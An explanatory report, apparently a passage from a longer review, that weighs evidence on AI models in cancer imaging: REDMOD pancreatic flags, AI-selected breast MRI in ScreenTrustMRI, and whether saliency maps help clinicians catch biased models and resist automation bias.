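The group's earlier work is another reason for caution. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports that a previous model from Mukherjee and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.98 on the same task, compared with 0.82 in the new study. The earlier study had 155 future patients and 265 controls, and people outlined each pancreas by hand. The new study had a larger share of controls, but that alone cannot explain the drop, because AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. Perhaps the earlier controls were easier to tell apart from future patients, or the hand-drawn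 outlines helped in a way that automatic ones do not. The 0.82 is the better guide to what the method can do in a hospital, where nobody will have time to outline every pancreas by hand.

### Whether the texture comes from the cancer

As with the knee X-rays, a model can predict the label without detecting the disease. The team matched the groups by age, sex and scan date, which should remove some shortcuts, but the matching was loose. The future patients averaged 69 years old and the controls 64, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the study's journal, *Gut*. A texture that changes with age would separate the two groups slightly.

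When patients had two scans months apart, REDMOD gave the same result for both 90–92% of the time. In its press release, BMJ Group takes this as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease, but consistency cannot show that. A model that responded to some harmless, permanent trait of a patient's pancreas would be just as consistent. Some of this agreement would also be expected by chance, because most people are not flagged on either scan. Two unrelated tests that each flagged 19% of healthy people would agree on 69% of them.

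The results by time before diagnosis raise a similar doubt. Sensitivity was 75% at three to twelve months before diagnosis, 75% at one to two years and 68% at more than two years. If REDMOD detected a growing cancer, one might expect it to do clearly better as the diagnosis approached. Nearly constant sensitivity fits equally well with REDMOD detecting a lasting trait that makes cancer more likely, such as a damaged pancreas. But the team included only scans on which radiologists had seen nothing. This excluded tumours that were already visible, which REDMOD would probably have detected most easily, so the lack of a clear rise is weak evidence that it was detecting something other than cancer. Detecting a risk trait would still help a hospital decide whom to watch, but the difference would matter much more to anyone hoping to find and remove a tumour.

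The tests at other places included only people without cancer. Specificity was 81.3% in 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% in 80 patients from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. These results make it less likely that an unfamiliar scanner would cause many false alarms, though with only 80 patients the second figure could plausibly lie between 78% and 93%. They don't measure sensitivity, since a model that never flagged anyone would have a specificity of 100%. The 219 future patients did come from several hospitals, which gives some protection against a shortcut found at only one.

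The patients were not ethnically diverse, and the team did not compare results across racial and ethnic groups. As with the chest X-ray models, using one threshold for all patients could therefore produce more false alarms in one group than in another.

All the scans were old, and the team knew each patient's outcome. This is common in the field. All 15 studies in the meta-analysis *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* were retrospective.

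### How many flags would be right

About one in eight people in the test set (63 of 493) later had cancer. REDMOD flagged 46 of them, along with about 81 of the 430 healthy people, so 36% of its flags were right. The study's title includes the phrase "low-prevalence setting", but the cancer is much rarer than one in eight in almost any group a hospital might scan.

Suppose one person in a hundred will develop it. Among 1,000 people, REDMOD would flag about 7 of the 10 future patients and 187 of the 990 others. About 4% of its flags would then be right. The general formula, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of people who will develop the disease, is:

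positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

The table applies it to three groups, using a sensitivity of 73%, and compares the specificity from the main test with the higher specificity from the NIH collection.

| Share who will develop the cancer | Flags that are right, specificity 81.1% | Flags that are right, specificity 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (the test set) | 36% | 46% |
| 3% (a high-risk group) | 11% | 15% |
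| 1% | 4% | 6% |

Hardly anyone proposes scanning the general population. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommends against screening people without known high-risk features, because the disease is rare and false positives do harm. Goenka's proposed use corresponds to the middle row of the table. In an interview for Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026), he presents REDMOD as a way to find people who need closer follow-up, not as a diagnostic test. He says a flag, combined with other factors, might raise a patient's estimated three-year risk from 3% to 12–15%. The table gives 11–15%, so his estimate is consistent with the published figures. But the estimate assumes that specificity holds up in such patients, and Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that nobody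 has yet tested the model at the prevalence expected in actual use.

His high-risk group is people with newly developed diabetes, which can be an early effect of the cancer. Restricting REDMOD to them makes its flags more credible but limits how many cancers it can find, because only about a quarter of pancreatic cancer patients develop diabetes in the three years before their cancer diagnosis. Even if everyone in that quarter had a scan, a model with 73% sensitivity would catch about 18% of all pancreatic cancers.

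In the high-risk group, about 13% of the radiologists' flags would be right, compared with 11% of REDMOD's, so a flag from one of the two radiologists would be slightly more informative. The model's contribution is that it flags more scans.

### Early signs that a doctor can measure

Other work published in 2026 points to a sign that is easier to check, which is how fast the pancreas shrinks. Nakahodo and colleagues used software to measure pancreas volume on series of CT scans from 40 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 61 who did not. The pancreas shrank faster in those who developed cancer, even though the team excluded scans from the last year before diagnosis. The difference did not depend on whether the patients had diabetes.

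Shrinkage is hard to judge by eye on a single scan because healthy people's pancreases vary so much, but people can name it and measure it. A radiologist who doubts the result can outline the organ on an old scan and a new one and compare the volumes. Nakahodo's team checked every automatic outline and excluded 61 scans on which the software had failed or the pancreas was too unclear to measure.

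The evidence is still thin. Healthy people rarely have years of CT scans, so the team used skin cancer patients as controls, and these patients may have differed from the others in ways that affect the pancreas. The lack of scans would also limit the sign's use in practice, since detecting it takes at least three scans over five years. The researchers searched 1,129 cases of pancreatic malignancy and found 40 patients they could use.

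The strongest results for AI in pancreatic imaging come from a somewhat different task, finding tumours that are already there. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes PANDA, a model for CT scans taken without contrast dye, which reached a specificity of 99.9% in 20,530 consecutive patients. If one person in a hundred had the disease, 88% of the flags from a model with that specificity and REDMOD's sensitivity would be correct. PANDA also detects lesions, so a doctor knows where to look. But the review found no imaging study, of PANDA or any other model, showing that patients are diagnosed earlier or live longer as a result.

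### Acting on a flag with nothing to biopsy

When REDMOD flags a high-risk patient, the chance of cancer within three years is perhaps one in nine. Removing the pancreas would therefore be a mistake for about eight out of nine such patients. Taking a tissue sample is less drastic, but the model does not indicate where to take it, and a sample that misses the abnormal cells cannot rule out cancer. Mayo Clinic says researchers are studying whether the signal is strongest where the tumour later appears.

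Goenka suggests several next steps, including endoscopic ultrasound (in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the throat to image the pancreas from the stomach), MRI, blood tests and molecular imaging. Any of these could confirm a flag by finding a tumour, but a clear result would not rule out cancer. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients have a scan and REDMOD flags 205 of them, 22 of whom will develop cancer. Suppose the follow-up test can detect half of the cancers at this stage and raises no false alarms. It finds 11, leaving 194 people with a flag, a clear result and no further tests to try. Of these, 11, or 6%, will still develop the disease, which is twice the risk they had before anyone ran the model.

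Running REDMOD again would not settle whether a flag is correct either. It usually gives the same result on repeat scans, so a false alarm will probably recur. A later scan helps mainly because a tumour may by then have grown large enough for a radiologist to see.

Screening programmes for breast and lung cancer have agreed steps for borderline findings. For example, a suspicious mammogram can lead to an MRI scan. Goenka acknowledges that no such pathway exists for scans that REDMOD flags, and doctors have little experience to base one on. In *Seeing the unseen*, a commentary in *Gut*, Michl and Roth (2026) welcome the prospect of finding pancreatic cancers before they are visible, but point out that doctors very rarely come across one in a patient without symptoms.

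Until such a pathway exists, the most defensible use of a flag is to schedule closer surveillance for someone already at high risk, and to decide beforehand how often to scan and when to stop. The doctor should also not read too much into a scan without a flag. In the high-risk group, an unflagged scan would lower the estimated three-year risk from 3% to about 1%, but REDMOD missed 27% of the future cancers in its test. For now, these decisions arise only in research, because the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved the model for clinical use.

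### The AI-PACED trial

The Mayo team's AI-PACED is a prospective study of patients whose outcomes are not yet known. It began on 24 March 2026 in Rochester, Minnesota, and the team plans to enrol 100 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*. Participants are between 50 and 85, have had diabetes for no more than 180 days, and score at least 3 on ENDPAC, a scale that estimates how likely new diabetes is to come from pancreatic cancer.

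Participants choose one of three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute's record. One group has a CT scan and gives blood at the start, after 6 months and after 12 months. Another only gives blood, and the third does neither. The researchers will check the medical records of all three groups for pancreatic cancer diagnoses for up to three years.

The trial should provide the first real information about the burden of false alarms, because it aims to count them and the procedures they lead to. It will compare, with blinding, how soon the AI and the routine radiology reports detect each cancer. It will also count how many cancers doctors find at stage 0 or I, when surgery may still cure them. This is a better measure than survival after diagnosis, because a patient diagnosed 475 days earlier counts as surviving 475 days longer even if they die on the same day.

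But AI-PACED is a feasibility study, too small to show whether the flags are right. At a three-year risk of 3%, about three of the 100 participants will develop the cancer, and they may not be in the group that has scans. Even if everyone chose the scans, REDMOD would be expected to flag two of the three, along with about 18 people who will stay healthy. Participants also choose their own group, which makes the comparison between groups unreliable because people already worried about a symptom may prefer a scan. A trial would have to scan about 2,100 such patients and follow them for three years to observe 63 cancers, as many as in the retrospective test.

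## Breast cancer risk flagged on normal mammograms and checked by MRI

Doctors have no dependable way to confirm REDMOD's flags, but in breast screening they can dependably check a flag with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). MRI with an injected contrast dye finds many cancers that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, does not show. This kind of MRI costs too much to offer to every woman, so a screening programme has to choose who gets it.

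Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each one. Even so, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which cause symptoms between a negative screen and the next one. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, some were visible but the radiologists missed them, and some were hidden by dense tissue. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used an AI tool to pick out women who might have such a cancer and tested whether an MRI scan helped them.

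### How the tool scores a mammogram

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AISmartDensity, a tool that combines three neural networks. The first estimates underlying risk. The team trained it on mammograms of women who did not have cancer at the time, to distinguish those who were diagnosed within five years from those who stayed healthy. The second estimates masking, meaning how easily the tissue could hide a tumour. The team trained it to rank normal mammograms by how difficult radiologists found them to read. The third scores suspicious signs. The team trained it to distinguish mammograms with a current cancer from normal ones, and combined it with a commercial program that does the same job.

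The three scores are on different scales, so the software standardises each one before combining them:

standardised score = (score − average) / standard deviation

It then averages the three scores and adjusts for age, so a woman with an ordinary score for suspicious signs can still get a high overall score if her risk and masking scores are high enough.

The masking network reproduces a judgement that radiologists make by eye. The risk network is the most likely to use features humans cannot perceive, since radiologists barely beat chance at a similar task when they saw each mammogram for half a second. The suspicious signs are probably a mixture of perceptible and imperceptible features. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mammograms showed subtle signs in hindsight, and they planned a study in which radiologists would read them again. Some of these cancers were probably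 visible but missed, as with the pancreas scans.

The tool does more than measure breast density, which radiologists can already grade by eye. The table uses the four standard grades.

| Breast density | Women screened | Share the tool flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 6,927 | 0.1% |
| Scattered dense tissue | 19,170 | 1.9% |
| Mostly dense, unevenly spread | 27,742 | 11% |
| Extremely dense | 5,515 | 12% |

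Only 682 of the 4,103 flagged women had extremely dense breasts. Offering MRI to every woman with extremely dense breasts would have excluded the other 83% of flagged women and included 4,833 women the tool did not flag.

### From a flag to a biopsy

The flagged women had the top 6.9% of scores among 59,354 women. Radiologists had read all their mammograms as negative. The hospital invited 3,821 of the flagged women to join the trial (it missed the rest because of a delay in processing images), and 1,315 accepted. The team randomly assigned 663 to have an MRI scan and the other 652 to have none. Of the 663, 559 had the scan.

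The scans led to 36 cancer diagnoses, or 64.4 per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 46.8 to 88.1). At each step towards a diagnosis, the women who remained were more likely to have cancer.

| Step | Women | Share diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| MRI after a flag | 559 | 6.4% |
| MRI showed something that needed more tests | 95 | 37.9% |
| Biopsy | 71 | 50.7% |

The score alone would be a poor reason to operate, because about 15 of every 16 flagged women who had an MRI were not diagnosed with cancer. But MRI shows where the suspicious tissue is, so doctors know where to put the biopsy needle. They guided 62 biopsies by ultrasound and 9 by MRI. In the remaining 24 women, they could not find the spot again well enough to take a sample, and the team scheduled further MRI scans over two years. Radiologists had graded the findings in nearly all of those 24 women as probably benign.

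Making the 36 diagnoses also involved 35 biopsies that found no cancer, plus the wait for those 24 women. Most of the cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. Their median size was 13 mm, compared with 15.8 mm for cancers that mammography finds at a similar centre in the Stockholm area and 19.6 mm for interval cancers there.

### Comparison with selection by density

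Salim and colleagues compared their result with DENSE, a Dutch randomised trial that offered MRI to women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a negative mammogram. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a quarter of the Swedish rate.

The difference greatly affects the cost of finding each cancer. The Swedish team assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram and that ordinary screening finds cancer in about 0.5% of women. On these assumptions, finding one cancer costs as much as 200 mammograms with ordinary screening, 155 with MRI at the ScreenTrustMRI rate, and about 600 with MRI at the DENSE rate.

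But the two trials differed in more than how they selected women. The women were of different ages and lived in different countries. Participation also differed. In DENSE, 59% of the women invited had the scan, according to *Re-attendance in supplemental breast MRI screening rounds of the DENSE trial*, while only 34% accepted the Swedish invitation. Women who worry about cancer, perhaps because a relative had it, may be more likely to accept, and 19% of those scanned in Stockholm had a relative with breast cancer.

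Such differences can matter a lot. Another MRI study that Salim and colleagues cite scanned women at average risk and found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, more than DENSE found in women chosen for their dense breasts. Dense tissue hides tumours and goes with a higher risk, so it is implausible that selecting by density is worse than hardly selecting at all. Still, the Swedish rate is about twice the highest rate in any of the earlier MRI studies the team discusses, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is nearly three times the DENSE figure. The AI score is probably a better way than density to choose women for MRI, but how much better is uncertain.

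The rate would also fall if the same women were scanned again, because a first MRI finds tumours that have built up undetected over years. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that the second round of DENSE found only 5.8 cancers per 1,000 scans. A hospital that planned for 64 per 1,000 in every round would overestimate how many cancers it would find.

### Early detection failures over 27 months

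Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the scans helped. Some of the tumours might have been found at the next mammogram while still small, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore early detection failure, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes.

*The Lancet* published the main results in November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the failure rate over 27 months was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the group without MRI. The difference is 21.3 per 1,000, or one failure avoided for about every 47 women assigned to MRI.

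Based on the 2024 results, about 40 of those 47 women would have the scan. Seven of them would need more tests, five would have a biopsy, and two or three would learn they had cancer. Only one of the 47 would avoid a failure, so more than half of the cancers that MRI found probably would not have become failures within the follow-up period.

These rates rest on very few failures, 17 among 652 women (26.1 per 1,000) and about three among 663 (4.8 per 1,000). Exactly three would be 4.5 per 1,000, so the team may have left a few women out of the analysis. If MRI made no difference, a split as lopsided as 3 to 17 would occur about once in 400 trials, so chance is a poor explanation. But the size of the effect is uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true failure rate without MRI could be anywhere from 1.6 to 30 times the rate with it, and avoiding one failure could require assigning between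 about 30 and 130 women to MRI.

The result also depends on which cancers the team counted. A quarter of the invasive cancers that MRI had found by 2024 measured about 17 mm or more, so at least seven were over the 15 mm limit. Three cancers had reached the lymph nodes. Yet the final rate implies only about three failures in the whole MRI group, so the count seems to leave out cancers that the extra scan found. One argument for leaving them out is that those tumours were probably already large when the women had their mammograms, so no follow-up scan could have caught them small, and finding them within months is still better than finding them two years later. But equally large hidden tumours in the other group would have counted as failures once they were found. Adding seven failures to the MRI group would make the comparison 10 against 17, a difference that chance could easily produce.

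The result for interval cancers alone does not have this problem, and it accounts for most of the benefit. Hall gives a reduction of 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 13 cancers in a group of this size, and compares it with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The DENSE figure is close to the estimated effect on women who had the scan. Among all the women DENSE invited, including the many who did not have the scan, interval cancers fell from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000.

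### What random assignment proves

Because MRI was offered at random, the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including any features the networks detected in their mammograms. The difference in interval cancers is therefore very likely due to the offer of a scan. An overseer can accept this without knowing which features the tool uses.

The trial tested MRI rather than the tool, though, since every woman in both groups had a high score. It shows that MRI helps women whom AISmartDensity flags, but not whether MRI would have helped women chosen in some other way just as much. To compare the tool with breast density directly, researchers would have to randomly assign women to one selection method or the other and count the failures among everyone screened, including women whom neither method picked.

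Some evidence about the tool comes from women outside the randomised groups. Gudmundsson (2026) writes in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, a Swedish news report based on a Karolinska Institute announcement, that women with low scores had just under 3 failures per 1,000, while flagged women without MRI had about nine times that rate. This comparison checks the score against outcomes, and the tool clearly passes, even allowing for the fact that the flagged women were volunteers and may have been at higher risk for that reason.

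The same figure limits what MRI could achieve in women with low scores. If only 3 in 1,000 have a failure, more than 330 women would need a scan to avoid one failure, even if MRI prevented every one, compared with 47 in the flagged group. So the tool is much better than choosing women at random. Whether it is also better than choosing them by breast density can so far be judged only by comparing different trials.

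Most failures would still happen to women the tool did not flag, because there are far more of them. Gudmundsson gives final totals of 59,810 women screened and 4,555 flagged, slightly more than in 2024. If nobody had MRI, the flagged women would have about 119 failures, at 26.1 per 1,000, and the other 55,255 would have about 160, at just under 3 per 1,000. A hospital should not treat a low score as a reason to ignore a lump or lengthen the gap between mammograms.

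The trial did not measure deaths either. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether earlier detection affects mortality, and that they have yet to study cost-effectiveness. Fewer interval cancers should mean fewer deaths, since interval cancers tend to be aggressive, but earlier detection does not always bring the expected benefit. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study of high-risk women in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer.

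### Why a second instrument makes the score acceptable

A radiologist who looks again at a flagged mammogram may see nothing, as with a REDMOD flag, but the hospital can check the flag with MRI. MRI forms images differently, so it would not repeat an error caused by a quirk of the X-ray machine. Dense tissue, which hides tumours on a mammogram, does not reduce MRI's sensitivity. A biopsy then checks what the MRI finds.

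The tool's score therefore determines only who gets another test. A woman who is wrongly flagged undergoes a 12-minute scan with an injection and has a roughly one in nine chance of being called back over something that turns out not to be cancer. That is a real burden, but it is far smaller than the harm from an unnecessary operation on the pancreas.

A clear result is also more reassuring here than it is for the pancreas. In ScreenTrustMRI, the women assigned to MRI later had 4.8 failures per 1,000, not far above the rate in women with low scores, even though one in six never had the scan. Doctors can send most flagged women back to ordinary screening after one clear MRI.

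MRI also confirms cancers quickly, which helps an overseer notice when the tool stops working. The developers trained the tool only on images from one manufacturer, Hologic, and the trial used only one model of Hologic machine. If a hospital with different equipment adopted the tool and scanned 100 flagged women, it should find about six cancers at the trial's rate, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 800. A hospital that found none would have good reason to stop using the tool within months, without waiting years for interval cancers to appear. If it found two or three, it would need more scans to determine whether the tool was failing or the low count was due to chance.

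MRI cannot reveal cancers in women who are not scanned, so the hospital also has to track interval cancers among the women the tool did not flag. The MRI results validate the total score as a way of choosing women for scans, but they do not confirm that each component score measures what it is named for. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the risk or masking score was higher than the score for suspicious signs. Salim and colleagues take this as a reason to keep all three networks. This finding does not show that the "risk" network measures a lasting tendency to develop cancer, because these women already had tumours and the network might have been responding to them.

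Ultrasound could also serve as the second instrument. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes J-START, a Japanese randomised trial in women aged 40 to 49, in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and roughly halved the proportion of interval cancers. Ultrasound in J-START and MRI in DENSE were both useful without an AI tool, but the tool reduces the number of women to scan.

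A second instrument can also help while developers are still building a model. Researchers in Cambridge used paired contrast-enhanced scans to build RADAR, a kidney tool from December 2026. A scan with contrast dye can show what a plain scan of the same patient does not. Developers can take the correct answer from the enhanced scan and train a model to predict it from the plain one, so the model need not learn the mistakes of people reading plain scans. The accuracy of these labels still depends on the enhanced scans.

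AISmartDensity is currently a research tool and is not approved for clinical use, although a regulator has authorised a different mammogram risk score. The tool's developers, who have applied for a patent, ran the trial at a single hospital. Another team should repeat the trial with other equipment before a screening programme relies on the tool.

### The Mirai trial

A trial in California applies the same approach to Mirai, another AI model that estimates breast cancer risk from a mammogram. According to the National Cancer Institute, the University of California, San Francisco is running the trial mainly to measure how many cancers MRI finds in women whom Mirai scores as high-risk. *AI (Mirai)-guided supplemental MRI to find breast cancer in women* lists 400 planned participants, aged 40 to 89, at four sites. MRI would find about 26 cancers among them at the ScreenTrustMRI rate, or about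 7 at the DENSE rate, so the trial should be large enough to show which rate Mirai's is closer to.

Every participant will have an MRI. The researchers will compare the rate of interval cancer among participants with the rate among high-scoring women who did not have MRI, some of them past patients. As in AI-PACED, women will not be randomly assigned to these groups, so a lower rate among participants would be weaker evidence than the Swedish result.

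The trial will, however, record each woman's lifetime risk according to Tyrer-Cuzick, a conventional model based on facts such as family history, and compare the cancers found in women above and below 20%. ScreenTrustMRI could not do this because the Swedish team lacked the patient information that traditional risk models need. If MRI finds about as many cancers in the lower-risk group, Mirai is identifying women whom doctors using the conventional model would not have sent for a scan. If nearly all the cancers are in the higher-risk group, the hospital could get most of the benefit from a questionnaire that any doctor can read.

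## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a misleading signal

A hospital without a second instrument like MRI usually relies on clinicians to notice when a model is wrong, perhaps with the help of saliency maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Whether regulators should require such transparency is disputed, but experiments have tested whether explanations help people catch a faulty model.

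### An experiment with deliberately biased models

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

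Each participant assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six patients had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a model the team had deliberately biased, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see a saliency map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

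Without help, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or reversed more than half of the harm, but they very probably did not reverse all of it.

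If a share p of patients get the standard model's predictions and the rest get biased ones, the average change in accuracy without maps is 2.9·p − 11.3·(1 − p). The model therefore improves clinicians' average accuracy only if p is above 80%. With maps, the threshold is 67%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The team had trained one network to predict age but presented its output as a probability of pneumonia. Its explanation maps highlighted bone outside the lungs, although pneumonia is a lung infection. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions. Most of the harm from biased predictions came from lower specificity, which means that participants more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

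The participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better, and the online survey put no real patients at risk. But the bias was easier to spot than many real shortcuts would be. For example, if a network relied on how a scanner processed the lung area, its map would highlight the lungs and look reasonable.

### How a saliency map is computed

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, describe two main ways to make a saliency map. One is to cover or blur part of the picture, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every part. The other uses the same kind of calculation as training, but the computer leaves the network alone and works out how the output f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter:

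importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

SmoothGrad, one of several refinements, averages the maps from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, which makes the result less speckled.

A map made this way shows where the network responded but not which feature it responded to. Suppose a patch has two pixels with brightness p and q. One network outputs p + q, which measures the patch's overall brightness. Another outputs p − q, which measures the contrast between the pixels. Both pixels have an importance of 1 in both networks, so the two maps are identical. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a highlighted area of lung cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to fluid, an unnamed texture or traces of image compression.

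Maps can also differ between networks that perform equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks of six designs to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Several designs predicted the ratings well, and retraining the same design typically gave similar maps, but maps from different designs generally agreed only weakly. The designs may have used different features, so each map could still be accurate for its own network. A hospital that switches to an equally accurate model therefore cannot assume the old model's maps still apply.

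### Shortcuts planted in the training images

To test whether explanations reveal a shortcut, researchers need a model known to use one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by adding an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the artefact to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model switched less than 10% of the time.

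They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65–0.81, depending on the method. The sound model did not use the tag, but its maps still scored 0.46–0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably showed that the faulty model used the blurred background, which people could not readily see.

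The team also tested concept activation. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and the method measures how strongly the model's output depends on that concept. This worked for tags and stripes but did poorly on blur, even when the researchers tested for blur specifically. The method also requires someone to suspect the right concept. For example, an overseer who can't see race in X-rays could still use hospital records to group them by race, but only if they thought to test for it.

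Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for faulty models.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
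| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and had concept activation explanations rejected the faulty models. Participants who saw saliency maps gave sound models a median rating of 4 and faulty models a 3, so the maps had some use. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and an overseer needs a clearer warning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both could be right, because a faulty model's maps may differ measurably from a sound model's without a person knowing which differences matter.

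### Removing detail from mammograms

Instead of asking for an explanation, an overseer can remove one kind of information from the images and see whether people and models get worse. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this with mammograms from 720 screening examinations. They weakened the fine detail with a low-pass filter, as in the race experiments. It multiplies the strength of each pattern in the image by

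exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is how fine the pattern is and D₀ sets the severity of the filter. A pattern with D = D₀ keeps 61% of its strength, and one twice as fine keeps 14%.

Ten radiologists read every examination once, each time at one of nine filter settings chosen at random, including no filter. The team ran five networks on every examination at all nine settings. They compared each group's performance on filtered images with its performance on unfiltered ones, and analysed two kinds of cancer separately.

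Filtering made both the radiologists and the networks worse at identifying cancerous microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists did not need. This difference disappeared when the team analyzed the two kinds of cancer together.

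Seven radiologists marked as many as three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, filtering only the area outside these regions affected the networks about as much as filtering the whole image. A radiologist checking only the suspicious regions would therefore have missed most of the fine detail the networks used.

Radiologists noticed the blurring at most filter settings, so they could see much of this detail even though they did not rely on it. The networks did not need it for soft tissue lesions either, since networks trained on filtered images identified cancerous ones about as well as the original networks did on unfiltered images. The original networks probably did worse on filtered images mainly because blurred images were unfamiliar. An overseer who distrusts the fine detail could ask for a network trained without it, although this would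 make microcalcifications harder to detect. The evidence is limited because the test set had only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) later applied a more targeted version of this test to nine commercial general-purpose AI models in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They used software to replace lesions in 219 images with plausible surrounding tissue, then asked the models whether the lesion was present. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact.

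The models were right on 83–89% of the original images, but they reported the lesion on 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased. They reported lesions on only 9–31% of images that had never contained one, so something left in the edited images probably influenced them. Incomplete erasure probably does not fully explain this, because the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on 20 images where specialists agreed it was gone.

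Training on erased images reduced the problem, but perhaps only for edited images. A small model trained this way reported 9.6% of the erased lesions. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each with one image that showed a polyp and one that didn't, it did no better than the model it was built from.

### When radiologists follow a model and when they overrule it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

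| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read these mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may simply have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the suggestions did not come from real software and were wrong so often.

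*Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, tested a commercial AI program with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the program, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the program missed fell from 71% to 39%, and that the readers made 0.44 fixations per second on these images instead of 0.47. The change in fixations is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may also have judged what they saw differently.

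By contrast, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 normal cases that the program wrongly marked. The program's scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the marks had scores of only 10–35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something as suspicious fell from six to two.

These results are a particular concern for models that use features people cannot see. A reader may overlook a visible cancer when it is not marked, and may dismiss a mark on normal-looking tissue because they see nothing there. If radiologists treated REDMOD's flags this way, they would discard the flags for visually occult cancers, the only cancers that a second look could not find.

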